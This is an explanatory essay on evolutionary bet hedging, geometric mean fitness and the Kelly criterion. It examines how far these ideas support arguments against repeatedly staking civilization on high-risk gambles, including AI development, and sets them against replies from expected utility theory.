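# Evolutionary bet hedging and geometric mean fitness as an argument about gambles with civilization at stake

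## Why selection in a changing environment does not favour the highest average

Bet hedging is an evolutionary strategy that gives up some average reproductive success for steadier success across generations. A desert plant that leaves some of its seeds dormant does worse on average than one whose seeds all sprout, but its descendants may be the only ones left after a drought. Biologists explain this with the geometric mean, which bad years lower much more than they lower the ordinary average. The same mathematics underlies the Kelly criterion, a rule for how much of one's wealth to stake on a favourable bet. Several writers have used it to argue that humanity should not repeatedly stake civilization on gambles that look good on average, including the development of advanced AI. The strength of that argument depends on how well the conditions behind the biological result apply to civilization,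 and those conditions are narrower than short summaries usually suggest.

### Two kinds of average

Most of the explanation is that offspring numbers multiply across generations. Frank (2011), in *Natural selection. I. Variable environments and uncertain returns on investment*, begins with two families. In the first, an individual has two offspring, each of which has two, making four grandchildren. In the second, an individual has three offspring, each of which has one, making three grandchildren. Both families average two offspring per generation, but the steadier one leaves more descendants.

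So there are two averages to keep apart. The arithmetic mean fitness of a type is the ordinary average of its reproductive success over the environments it may meet. Its geometric mean fitness is the nth root of the product of its reproductive success over n generations:

G = (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean is the constant growth factor that would have brought the lineage (an ancestor and all its descendants of the same genetic type) to the same size in the same time. For the family with three grandchildren, the arithmetic mean is 2 and the geometric mean is √3, about 1.73.

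Stearns (2000), in *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, compares a type whose reproductive success alternates between 2 and 3 with one whose success alternates between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5 per generation, but after six generations the first has left 2³ × 3³ = 216 descendants and the second 1³ × 4³ = 64. A type that produced exactly 2.5 every generation would have left about 244. Since the average is the same in all three cases, the differences are due entirely to variation between generations, and greater variation leaves fewer descendants.

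A standard approximation gives the size of the penalty:

G ≈ μ − σ²/2μ

In the approximation G ≈ μ − σ²/2μ, G is the geometric mean, μ is the arithmetic mean and σ² is the variance, the average squared distance from the arithmetic mean. Stearns's two series both average 2.5 and have variances of 0.25 and 2.25, so the formula gives 2.45 and 2.05, against true values of 2.449 and 2. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so G is the exponential of the average log of reproductive success. The log curve flattens as it rises, so a good year adds less to the log than an equally large shortfall takes away. For a deviation δ from the mean, ln(1 + δ/μ) is roughly δ/μ − δ²/2μ². Over many years the first term averages to zero and the second to −σ²/2μ², which lowers G by about σ²/2μ. The approximation holds only for modest swings. For a type that alternates between 5 and 0, which also averages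 2.5, the formula gives a geometric mean of 1.25, but the true figure is zero because the lineage is dead after the first bad generation.

According to Stearns, Daniel Bernoulli used the geometric mean in his 1738 essay on risk, though biologists tend to credit E. R. Dempster's 1955 paper or one of its successors. The term "bet hedging" came later, and *Hedging one's evolutionary bets, revisited* traces it to the title of Slatkin's commentary on a model of Gillespie's.

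### A growing expectation and a vanishing population

Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On population growth in a randomly varying environment*, modelled a population that is multiplied each generation by a random growth rate, independent of the rates in other generations. The log of population size is then a sum of independent terms, so over many generations its distribution approaches a bell curve. The centre of that curve shifts each generation by the average log growth rate, which is the log of the geometric mean. Expected population size, however, is multiplied each generation by the arithmetic mean. If the arithmetic mean is above one and the geometric mean is below one, expected population size grows without limit while the probability of extinction approaches one.

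The expected size of a population can grow even as the typical population dies out. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations in a changing environment, starting with a hundred individuals and counting only whole individuals so that a population could reach zero. In one set of runs, they held the arithmetic mean growth rate at 1.005 and the good-year rate at 1.29. If 60 per cent of years are good, the bad-year rate must be about 0.58, and the geometric mean is about 0.935. After a hundred generations, the expected population is about 165. The typical population, which follows the geometric mean, has shrunk to about an eighth of one individual, so in practice it has already died out.

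Okabe and colleagues found almost certain extinction in these runs whenever good years outnumbered bad ones, since with the average held fixed the bad years then had to be very bad. A few exceptional populations escape, and they grow so large that they carry the average by themselves. The average is perfectly correct, but hardly any of the populations behind it look like it. (The same simulations also turned up cases in which the type with the higher geometric mean was not the likelier to survive to a given date.)

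### Wet years and dry years

Selection needs competing types. Seger and Brockmann published the standard example that includes them in 1987, and Starrfelt and Kokko (2012) work through it at length in *Bet-hedging*. An annual plant lives where each year is equally likely to be wet or dry, and every plant gets the same weather. Four genetic types compete: a dry-year specialist, a wet-year specialist, a generalist that does tolerably in both kinds of year, and a diversified type, each of whose seeds grows into the dry-year form with probability 0.44 and into the wet-year form otherwise. No plant can adjust its form to the year's weather.

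The first four columns of figures below come from Starrfelt and Kokko. They are relative numbers, so 1 might stand for a hundred seeds per plant. The last column, calculated from them, gives each type's population after 50 dry and 50 wet years as a multiple of the wet-year specialist's, if all four types start out equal in number.

| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Relative size after 100 years |
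|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 | 0.18 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 | 1 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 3.8 |
| Diversified | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 | 14 |

The wet-year specialist has the highest arithmetic mean fitness and the generalist the lowest. The diversified type has the highest geometric mean, followed by the generalist. The differences are small, but they compound. One wet year and one dry year together multiply the wet-year specialist's numbers by 1 × 0.6 = 0.6, and the diversified type's by 0.8152 × 0.776 ≈ 0.6326. The diversified type therefore gains on the specialist by a factor of about 1.054 with each such pair of years, and by a factor of about 14 over fifty pairs, regardless of the order in which the years occur.

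After a century of random weather, the wet-year specialist still has a larger *expected* population than the diversified type, by a factor of about 1.7, because some centuries have unusually many wet years. It finishes ahead only in centuries with at least 56 wet years, which is about one in seven. Stearns, drawing on the economist Paul Samuelson, cautions that risk-prone types can stay ahead for hundreds or even thousands of generations where very bad years are rare.

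Frank is harder on the principle. As a general guide, Frank writes, the slogan that selection maximizes geometric mean fitness "misleads as often as it helps". The trouble is that evolutionary success is relative. A type's share of the next generation depends on its reproductive success divided by the population's average. A type that already makes up most of the population pulls that average up along with itself, so a bumper year wins it little ground, whereas a rare type keeps nearly the whole benefit. Variance therefore costs a common type more than a rare one. In Dempster's model all members of a type share the same fate and the fortunes of the two types are unrelated. There, type 1 tends to increase when

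μ₁ − q₁σ₁² > μ₂ − q₂σ₂²

where q₁ and q₂ are the two types' shares of the population. At equal shares this is just a comparison of geometric means (for reproductive success close to one). At other shares the tendency can run the opposite way. Between the two specialists in the plant example, Starrfelt and Kokko calculate, the dry-year type tends to gain ground whenever it holds less than 44 per cent of the population, although its geometric mean is the lower of the two. In a very large, well-mixed population the higher geometric mean does win eventually. It is a poor guide to what happens next year.

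### Two ways to hedge

The generalist and the diversified type both make a lineage's success steadier, but in different ways. The generalist uses what biologists call conservative bet hedging, which lowers the variance of each individual's success (in this example, to zero). Diversified bet hedging spreads the members of a lineage over different bets. A single plant of the diversified type has a variance of about 0.042, calculated from the figures above, which is slightly more than the wet-year specialist's 0.040. But two wet-year specialists always do well or badly together, so their correlation is 1, while the correlation between two plants of the diversified type is about 0.01. Starrfelt and Kokko treat the two methods as ends of a single scale, since a strategy can combine them.

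Either method counts as bet hedging only because it lowers the arithmetic mean. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018), in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments*, use the term "insurance" for caution that raises the arithmetic mean. Their example is a small bird in winter. Fat makes the bird slower to dodge a predator, but too little of it means starving overnight, so birds store more when temperatures are more variable. The extra fat improves the bird's average chance of surviving even a single night, so no theory of lineages is needed to explain it. People often use "bet hedging" for behaviour that is only a sensible response to a risk where erring in one direction is worse than erring in the other.

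### Droughts that strike everyone, floods that strike one nest

In the plant example a dry year is dry for every plant. That assumption does most of the work. Starrfelt and Kokko bring it into the open by rewriting the approximation as

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

where σ² is now the variance in one individual's success and ρ is the correlation between two individuals of the same type in the same year. With ρ at one, the lineage pays the full penalty. With ρ near zero it pays almost nothing, however dangerous life is for each of its members. A drought is a correlated risk (economists also say aggregate risk): it strikes all members of a group at once. An independent, or idiosyncratic, risk strikes each member separately, and in a large group the losses average out within a generation.

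"Don't put all your eggs in one basket" is bad advice for independent risks of this kind. Suppose a mother lays two eggs, either both in one nest or one in each of two nests, and each nest floods with probability one half, independently of the others. Either way, she can expect one surviving offspring. With one nest she gets none or two, with equal probability. With two nests she gets none a quarter of the time, one half of the time and two the remaining quarter, which halves the variance. This matters to the individual mother but hardly at all to a genetic type with thousands of mothers, because about as many nests succeed as fail. Starrfelt and Kokko quote a criterion of Gillespie's for finite populations, which implies that in a population of 10,000 the second nest is worth building only if it reduces a mother's expected offspring by less than one twenty-thousandth of an offspring. A single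 flood covering the whole valley would wipe out the one-nest type, and the two-nest type as well unless one of each mother's nests were on higher ground. Exposure to different risks protects a lineage, and extra nests help only so far as they provide it.

Most environments lie somewhere in between. Starrfelt and Kokko rework the plant example for a landscape of patches, three quarters of which are dry in some years and one quarter in others. The correlation among specialists falls from 1 to 1/4, and the penalty for variable fitness shrinks by about the same proportion. The wet-year specialist's geometric mean rises from 0.775 to 0.794, which exceeds the generalist's 0.785. Some diversification still helps, though the best proportion of dry-year plants drops from 0.44 to about 0.30. If every year brought the same mixture of wet and dry patches, selection would favour the wet-year specialist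 alone because it has the highest arithmetic mean.

These results assume that seeds from all patches compete with one another. If seeds compete within each patch instead, the calculation changes, and two types may coexist indefinitely. Researchers also dispute how sharply variation over time differs from variation across space. The simulations in *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* found that both select for similar amounts of random difference between individuals, contrary to Starrfelt and Kokko. These simulations model a continuous trait under various patterns of dispersal and life history, so the disagreement is mostly about how far the simple case of two plant forms and two kinds of year generalizes.

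Luck can also even out within a single life. Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen (2019), in *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations*, simulated populations choosing between a safe payoff of 1.8 and a risky one that was equally likely to be 0.2 or 3.8, an average of 2. If each individual chooses once before reproducing and all have the same luck, the risky option has a geometric mean of about 0.87, and the safe option does much better. If payoffs add up over several independent choices before reproduction, good and bad luck begin to cancel. With these payoffs, the two options are about level at five choices per lifetime, and the risky one does better beyond that. Giving individuals separate luck also favours the risky option. Much therefore depends on how many independent payoffs are added together within each generation before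 the results multiply across generations.

### Seeds that wait

Desert annuals fit the theory's conditions unusually well, because a drought harms nearly every seedling at once. In the classic model, from Cohen (1966), *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, a fraction g of the seeds in the soil germinates each year and yields Y new seeds apiece, with Y depending on the year. The rest stay dormant, and a fraction v of them remains viable. The number of seeds in the soil is therefore multiplied by gY + (1 − g)v from one year to the next.

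Suppose that half of all years yield ten seeds per germinating seed, the other half yield none, and 80 per cent of dormant seeds survive each year. A type whose seeds all germinate multiplies fivefold per year on average but dies out in the first year with no yield. Long-run growth is fastest when about 46 per cent of the seeds germinate. This lowers the arithmetic mean from 5 to about 2.7 but raises the geometric mean from zero to 1.47. Cohen derived the best fraction for any combination of yields and seed survival, and a gambler who follows the Kelly criterion is solving much the same problem.

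If plants hedge their bets, those facing more variable years should hold more seed back. The Desert Laboratory's *bet hedging seed banks* summarizes Venable's 2007 test of this, which used more than two decades of records on ten species of desert annuals. Species whose reproductive success varied more from year to year did have lower germination fractions, and they tended to be the species most sensitive to rainfall in the growing season. But this is a correlation across ten species, and some other difference between them might explain it. In 2014 Gremer and Venable ran a more demanding test. They used models based on long-term records to compute the best germination fraction for each of twelve species of Sonoran Desert winter annuals, and these fractions corresponded well to the observed ones. The plants could also germinate somewhat more in favourable years, but not enough to make hedging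 unnecessary.

Few other cases are so well supported. Abley, Goswami and Locke (2024), in *Bet-hedging and variability in plant development*, show how scattered germination times in the laboratory plant *Arabidopsis* could protect a lineage from unpredictable lethal stresses, but they do not show that selection produced the scatter for that reason. A 2011 review by Simons graded the evidence for bet hedging in six steps and found few cases firmly established. The first step is describing a trait that might be bet hedging. The next three add measurements of how the environment varies, a genetic basis for the variability, and consequences for fitness. The fifth is an experiment showing a geometric mean advantage in a fluctuating environment, and the sixth is a match between the predicted and observed amount of hedging, the kind of evidence Gremer and Venable later supplied. *Serotoninergic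 Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* compares how strongly individual fruit flies differ in their attraction to light in strains from Finland and Kenya. Although its title presents bet hedging as established, the paper claims only the first three steps.

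## The argument against repeatedly staking everything

In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much a gambler with favourable odds should bet when there are many more bets to come. The answer is a fraction of the gambler's money, and never all of it unless winning is certain. Writers who want humanity to take more care with dangerous technologies have borrowed this result, along with two related ideas, one about averages over time and one about losses that end play. They argue that gains and losses multiply, so one bad enough loss cancels everything won before it, and that the gambles keep coming. If each gamble stakes everything, accepting every one with a good average almost surely ends in destruction, however good the average is.

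### How much to stake

Take an even-money bet, which pays a pound for every pound staked, and suppose the gambler wins with probability p. Staking a fraction f of current wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 + f after a win and by 1 − f after a loss. In a long run of bets, a share p are wins and the rest are losses, so the average growth in the logarithm of wealth per bet is

r(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

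Growth is fastest where the slope of this curve is zero, which happens when p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f). Solving for f gives the Kelly criterion for an even-money bet:

f = 2p − 1

A gambler with a 75 per cent chance of winning should stake half of current wealth each time, and one with a 51 per cent chance should stake 2 per cent. But staking everything maximizes expected wealth, which each bet multiplies by 1 + (2p − 1)f. The table shows both quantities for the 75 per cent bet after twenty rounds, starting from one unit of wealth.

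| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5 | 6.7 |
| 50% | 87 | 13.7 |
| 90% | 1,690 | 0.15 |
| 100% | 3,325 | 0 |

The gambler who stakes everything has a 0.3 per cent chance of winning all twenty bets and ending with about a million units. The expected value of 3,325 units comes entirely from that outcome.

A gambler who stakes more than the Kelly fraction can still get richer in the long run, only more slowly. With this bet, wealth still grows at stakes of 60 or 70 per cent, and growth turns negative above a threshold of about 84 per cent. *Betting Around the Clock* (2026) treats a stake above the threshold as ruinous, meaning that wealth eventually falls below any positive floor. It also shows that the threshold depends on the model of returns. In one example the Kelly stake is 6 per cent, and the threshold is about 12 per cent on the usual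 assumptions but 8 per cent under an alternative model. A bettor who trusts the wrong model therefore has less room for error than the formula suggests. The rule has worked in practice where the odds are known. According to *The Kelly Criterion And Utility Function Optimisation For Stochastic Binary Games* (2025), Thorp used it in the 1960s to size bets while counting cards at blackjack in Las Vegas.

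### From wealth to descendants

In *Non-genetic variability*, Levien, Min and colleagues (2020) compare Kelly's problem with Lewontin and Cohen's model of a population in a changing environment. In both, long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of a random growth factor. The gambler's wealth corresponds to the number of descendants in a lineage, and each round of betting corresponds to a generation. The stake corresponds to the part of the lineage exposed to a bad year, while the money kept back corresponds to the part that is not exposed, such as dormant seeds. Bacteria also have such a reserve. Levien and colleagues describe an experiment from the 1940s in which about one cell in a million survived penicillin. Later work on another species found that such survivors were present before exposure to the drug.

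For Cohen's desert annuals the correspondence is exact. In a good year of the earlier example, a germinating seed leaves 10 seeds where a dormant one would have left 0.8, or 12.5 times as many; in a bad year it leaves none. That is a bet at odds of 11.5 to 1. For odds of b to 1, Kelly's formula becomes

f = p − (1 − p)/b

Half of all years are good, so p = 0.5. With b = 11.5, the formula gives 0.46, the germination fraction found earlier. (The yearly loss of dormant seeds acts like a fixed charge on the whole bankroll, so it slows growth without changing the best stake.)

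McInerney, in *Never Bet It All*, makes the comparison for general readers and applies it to farming and careers. The essay's example of an all-in bet is the Irish potato crop of 1845, when farmers had planted many fields with a single high-yielding variety that had no resistance to blight. Andean farmers who plant a dozen varieties side by side accept a smaller harvest in most years and avoid that kind of loss. McInerney does not use the biology to argue about AI. The essay is also imprecise in calling diversity held in reserve the gambler's "edge", which means favourable odds. Diversity held in reserve corresponds instead to the money the gambler doesn't bet.

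### One player over time, many players at once

The physicist Ole Peters, who founded an approach called ergodicity economics, compares two ways of averaging the results of a repeated gamble. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) uses his standard example, in which a player repeatedly tosses a fair coin. Heads raises the player's wealth by 50 per cent and tails lowers it by 40 per cent. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5 per cent per round. But one head and one tail together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so the long-run factor per round is √0.9, or about 0.95.

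After a hundred rounds, players who began with £100 have about £13,000 on average, but the median player has 52 pence, and only about one in seven is ahead. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time for one player equals its average over many players at one moment. Wealth in this game is not ergodic, but *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that the growth rate of its logarithm is. Averaging that rate over many players therefore describes what a single player can expect in the long run. The distinction matters only because the results multiply. If heads added £50 and tails took £40, whatever the player's wealth, the ordinary average would be a good guide to a long series of tosses.

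The losses come from staking the whole fortune on every toss, not from the coin itself. If the player staked only a quarter of the fortune each time, heads would add 12.5 per cent and tails would take away 10 per cent, and wealth would grow by about 0.6 per cent per round.

### When one loss ends play

Wealth in Peters's game dwindles but never reaches zero. Ruin is a worse kind of loss that makes further play impossible, such as bankruptcy or extinction. Any gamble that risks ruin on every round has a geometric mean of zero.

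The best-known example comes from Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), in which the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Sam Bankman-Fried. Bankman-Fried then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite, someone who wants the greatest total welfare, should be risk-neutral about social welfare, valuing a gamble at the average of its payoffs. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt "very strongly" about it. Cowen then offered a 51 per cent chance to "double the Earth out somewhere else" against a 49 per cent chance that "it all disappears", and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing, double or nothing.

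Bankman-Fried first wanted to assume that the two Earths were in separate universes, since otherwise people might have colonized the second one anyway. He was then willing to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen asked, "Don't I just St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence?" (The St. Petersburg paradox concerns a coin game whose average payoff is infinite, though hardly anyone would pay much to enter it.) Bankman-Fried answered, "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence." He defended continuing to play, though he never explicitly said yes.

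After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22 times the starting value. The chance that anything is left is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12 per cent. In that case, which happens about once in 840 games, there are 1,024 Earths. Cowen was looking at the probability and Bankman-Fried at the expected value, and both had the arithmetic right. A Kelly bettor offered the same odds would stake 2 per cent of the Earth, but the game does not allow partial stakes.

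FTX collapsed later that year, and a court eventually sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison for defrauding its customers. Cowen (2024), in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*, reposted the exchange beside a report that Judge Kaplan had called him a man "willing to flip a coin" over the continued existence of life on earth. Confino (2024), in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking*, reports that Silver, a forecaster and former professional poker player who interviewed Bankman-Fried at length, thought him bad at judging odds. FTX was fraudulent and, in Silver's view, run by a poor judge of odds, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether someone with the right odds should accept Cowen's game.

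*Fermi Paradox and the St Petersburg Paradox* builds on the exchange to speculate that humanity sees no other civilizations because the advanced ones accepted bets of this kind and vanished. The post allows that accepting may even have been morally correct. It offers no evidence that such bets exist and does not use evolutionary biology.

One effective altruist has used ergodicity to argue that people can refuse Cowen's game and still judge actions by their consequences. Under this proposal, longtermists, who give great weight to the effects of present choices on future generations, should rely on expected value for one-off choices and for gains that add up, but switch to the long-run view when gambles repeat and their results multiply. A simulation used a game with better odds than Cowen's, in which each round has a 90 per cent chance of doubling the world's happiness and a 10 per cent chance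 of ending the world. Of 500 simulated worlds, the last ended after 59 rounds. The practical example is "virus hunting", in which laboratories look for dangerous viruses to help prepare vaccines. One such project might look good on average, but funding more of them year after year could raise the total risk of a catastrophic leak.

The proposal rests on the mathematics of repeated gambles rather than on evolution, and its author admits that a single play of Cowen's game remains a problem. It also leaves open how to tell a one-off choice from the first in a series. In the discussion that followed, another participant drew on population biology, comparing a world where everyone makes the same bets to a small population that bad luck can easily wipe out. By that reasoning, several advanced AI systems might be safer than one. This applies biology to AI, but the argument is about small numbers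 and lack of variety rather than geometric mean fitness.

### Civilization as the bankroll

The blogger Scott Alexander applied the Kelly criterion to civilization in March 2023, with AI as his main concern. He first concedes that opponents of nuclear power and new housing caused a great deal of harm while trying to prevent it, and that technology as a whole has been an excellent bet.

Alexander then describes a casino game with a coin that favours the gambler 75 per cent of the time. Staking everything on every toss gives the highest average, but nearly all of that average comes from very unlikely outcomes in which the gambler owns more money than exists in the world. The Kelly stake is half of the gambler's money on each toss. Alexander sorts technologies by how much they put at stake. Most fail in limited ways, so civilization loses part of what it has and carries on. A technology that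 could destroy the world is a 100 per cent stake, which a Kelly bettor refuses however good the odds. If humanity developed ten such technologies one after another, each with an even chance of destroying the world, the chance of surviving all ten would be 1 in 1,024.

Alexander nevertheless concedes that people should sometimes take such bets, which is sensible but does not follow from Kelly. When f = 1, the term (1 − p) ln(1 − f) is minus infinity for any p below one. Taken literally, the formula therefore rules out the bet whether the risk of extinction is one in a billion or one in two. Deciding which all-or-nothing bets are acceptable requires a separate judgement about how much risk is too much.

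The example's result also depends heavily on the even odds. If each of the ten technologies carried a 10 per cent risk, humanity would survive all of them about 35 per cent of the time, and at a 1 per cent risk, about 90 per cent of the time. Small risks add up with repetition, but ten rounds are not many. The mathematics also does not settle whether developing AI is one 100 per cent stake or a series of smaller ones. Alexander uses the gambling version of the argument throughout and does not appeal to evolution.

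### Local failures and systemic ones

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, base their argument on the risk of ruin rather than on the best size for a bet. If someone accepts a tiny "one-off" risk of ruin because it seems reasonable, and survives, the next such risk will seem just as reasonable. With a risk of one in ten thousand each time, the chance of ruin reaches one half after about 7,000 exposures and 99 per cent before 50,000. Taleb and colleagues conclude that people should treat total ruin as if it were inevitable wherever there is a genuine risk of it.

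That conclusion holds only if the risk stays above some fixed level, or at least doesn't fall too quickly. If the first gamble carries a 10 per cent risk of ruin and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving an endless series is about 81 per cent. So the argument is strongest against a society that keeps taking the same kind of risk without reducing it.

Taleb and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on repetition. They reason that extinction is permanent, so its harm is infinite, and any probability of it above zero outweighs every finite gain. This would rule out even a single gamble. But the argument depends on giving the future infinite value, and if every available option carries some risk of extinction, then every option has infinite expected harm and the argument cannot rank them. They avoid some of this problem by treating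 certain risks as practically zero and by reserving strict precaution for harms that can spread through a whole system and in which one event can outweigh all the others combined.

Taleb and colleagues use evolution as an example of how to take risks safely. They argue that most changes in nature begin locally. A harmful variant usually dies out where it arose, and oceans, mountains and deserts keep many other shocks from spreading, so selection has time to work before a new trait becomes common. People can bypass this process by introducing an engineered crop across much of the world at once. Risks that local trials would have kept independent, like a flood that destroys a single nest, then become correlated, like a drought that kills every seedling.

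On these grounds Taleb and colleagues want severe limits on genetically modified crops but accept ordinary cost-benefit analysis for small amounts of nuclear energy, since a reactor accident can do great damage without spreading everywhere. They do not discuss AI. They admire evolution for its long record of trial and error, but do not use bet hedging theory's argument from geometric mean fitness. They point out that life has survived trillions of variations over three billion years. That record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because observers can exist only on a planet where life has survived.

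### Gambling with AI

People arguing about AI now use the language of gambling more often than the mathematics. Confino reports that Silver sees Bankman-Fried as a warning of what might happen if someone with the same appetite for risk controlled AI. Silver also describes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as thinking the benefits too great not to gamble. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) recounts the episode and adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. A month later, in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) put the chance of everyone dying because of smarter-than-human AI at about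 50 per cent.

Irving's figure matches the odds in Alexander's example, but it covers the development of such AI as a whole rather than one of ten gambles. Someone who accepts the figure has good reason to object to gambling even once, without appealing to the Kelly criterion, ergodicity or bet hedging in desert plants. The argument from repetition matters most to people who think each step carries a small risk and a large enough benefit to be worth taking on average.

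Goertzel mentions Kelly by name in *Big Tech's Big Bets on the Singularity*, though he is discussing financial ruin. He relays an argument that technology companies are staking too much on AI, and says that staking even slightly more than the Kelly fraction guarantees eventual ruin. That overstates the rule, since long-run growth stays positive until the stake passes a higher threshold. A company that has borrowed heavily may well be past that threshold, but showing this requires estimating its odds and how much it has at stake.

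*Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) discusses Kelly, ergodicity economics and evolutionary accounts of attitudes to risk, but instead models an agent that maximizes its expected total reward over a series of decisions in a world with catastrophic states. Such an agent can still behave as if it disliked losses more than it liked equal gains, because a catastrophe takes away all the reward it might have earned later. Maximizing expected total reward can therefore justify a good deal of caution, but it gives no reason to refuse Cowen's game, where each further round raises the expected total by another 2 per cent.

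## The reply from expected utility theory

Cowen's double-or-nothing game looks attractive only to someone who values a second Earth as highly as the first. Economists do not assume that anyone does. In expected utility theory, a utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much a person values it, and the person picks the option with the highest average utility. If the function flattens as outcomes improve, even a single round of the game can be a bad bet, so the case for refusing it need not depend on repeated play.

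Suppose utility is the square root of the amount of happiness in the world, and present happiness is 1. Declining the game is worth √1 = 1, while playing is worth 0.51 × √2 + 0.49 × √0, or about 0.72. The doubled world is worth only 1.41 times as much as this one, so the player would need a chance of winning above about 71 per cent. On this account, Bankman-Fried's mistake, if he made one, was being risk-neutral, not taking an average.

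The case for averaging utility does not depend on repetition either. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences meet four conditions chooses as if maximizing the average of some utility function. The first two are that the person can compare any two options and that the preferences never run in a circle. The third is that mixing each of two options with the same other option, in the same proportions, does not reverse their order. The fourth, continuity, is that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B for certain. The theorem does not restrict the shape of the function, so it also allows a straight line.

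A concave utility function doesn't rule out every such game. A player with square-root utility refuses a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world but accepts a 51 per cent chance of quadrupling it, because the square root of 4 is 2 and 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, which is more than 1. Over ten rounds of that game, survival is as unlikely as in Cowen's. If the prizes grow fast enough, a player with any utility function that rises without limit will keep accepting such gambles. If the function has an upper limit, no prize justifies a 49 per cent risk of losing the present world once that world is worth more than 51 per cent of the best possible one. Many utilitarians dislike this solution because it makes an extra happy life count for less in a world that already has many.

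### Growth as one utility function among many

The logarithm of the geometric mean is the average of the logarithms, so maximizing long-run growth, as a Kelly bettor does, is the same as maximizing expected utility with a logarithmic utility function.

The logarithm is only one curve, however, and a fairly bold one. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares the two theories on a standard problem, in which an investor divides money between a safe asset and shares. Let m be the extra yearly return expected on shares and σ the standard deviation of that return. Wealth grows fastest when the fraction held in shares is m/σ². An expected-utility maximizer with the most commonly used kind of utility function holds

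m/(γσ²)

where γ measures how sharply the function curves. It is near zero for someone almost risk-neutral and exactly 1 for logarithmic utility. Only at γ = 1 do the two answers agree. With m at 5 per cent and σ at 16 per cent, the growth maximizer borrows in order to hold shares worth 195 per cent of their wealth, while someone with a γ of 3 holds 65 per cent. Even a defender of Kelly investing, Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, counts extremely large bets among its bad properties. Its good ones include the highest median wealth and the shortest time to reach a large goal.

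Someone who values every extra dollar equally has no reason to follow Kelly. In the earlier twenty-round example, staking everything had by far the highest expected value, even after accounting for the near-certainty of ruin. A longer horizon doesn't change this, because each all-in bet multiplies expected wealth by the same factor however many rounds remain.

When winnings are capped, maximising expected value over a whole game can be more cautious than Kelly betting. Take a game that starts with $25 and runs for 300 tosses of a coin that lands in the player's favour 60 per cent of the time, with winnings capped at $250. A player who plans the whole game solely to get the highest average payout opens with a bet of about $2, where Kelly would stake $5. That plan averages about $247, against $238 for Kelly betting.

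### Almost surely ahead

Paul Samuelson argued for decades that the gamble most likely to finish ahead is not necessarily the better one. In his best-known example, he offered a colleague a coin toss that would win $200 or lose $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a hundred such bets. A hundred tosses gain $5,000 on average, with about one chance in 2,300 of an overall loss. But as The Economist's *When does the case for long-term investment make sense?* explains, they also bring a small chance of losing far more than $100.

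In *Risk and Uncertainty*, published in 1963, Samuelson argued that the colleague was being inconsistent. Suppose he would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth he might reach during the series. After ninety-nine tosses he would want to skip the hundredth, so he would prefer ninety-nine tosses to a hundred. By the same reasoning he would prefer ninety-eight to ninety-nine, and so on down to none. The condition about wealth is essential, because a person who would accept the bet when richer can consistently refuse a single bet now and still want the series.

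These steps also work in reverse, which matters for the argument about civilization. If a gamble is worth taking at every level of wealth, then a long series of such gambles is worth taking too, even when the series almost certainly ends in ruin. Pointing out the ruin may lead someone to reconsider how they value outcomes, but it doesn't show that they reasoned wrongly about the series.

Samuelson also attacked the idea of judging a gamble by the chance of coming out ahead. In the St. Petersburg game, whatever fixed price a player pays per round, the chance of being ahead approaches one as the rounds continue. A person who looked only at that chance would agree to any price. The rule can also rank gambles in a cycle. Suppose three independent gambles each have three equally likely payoffs. The first pays 2, 4 or 9, the second 1, 6 or 8, and the third 3, 5 or 7. The first then beats the second,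 the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9.

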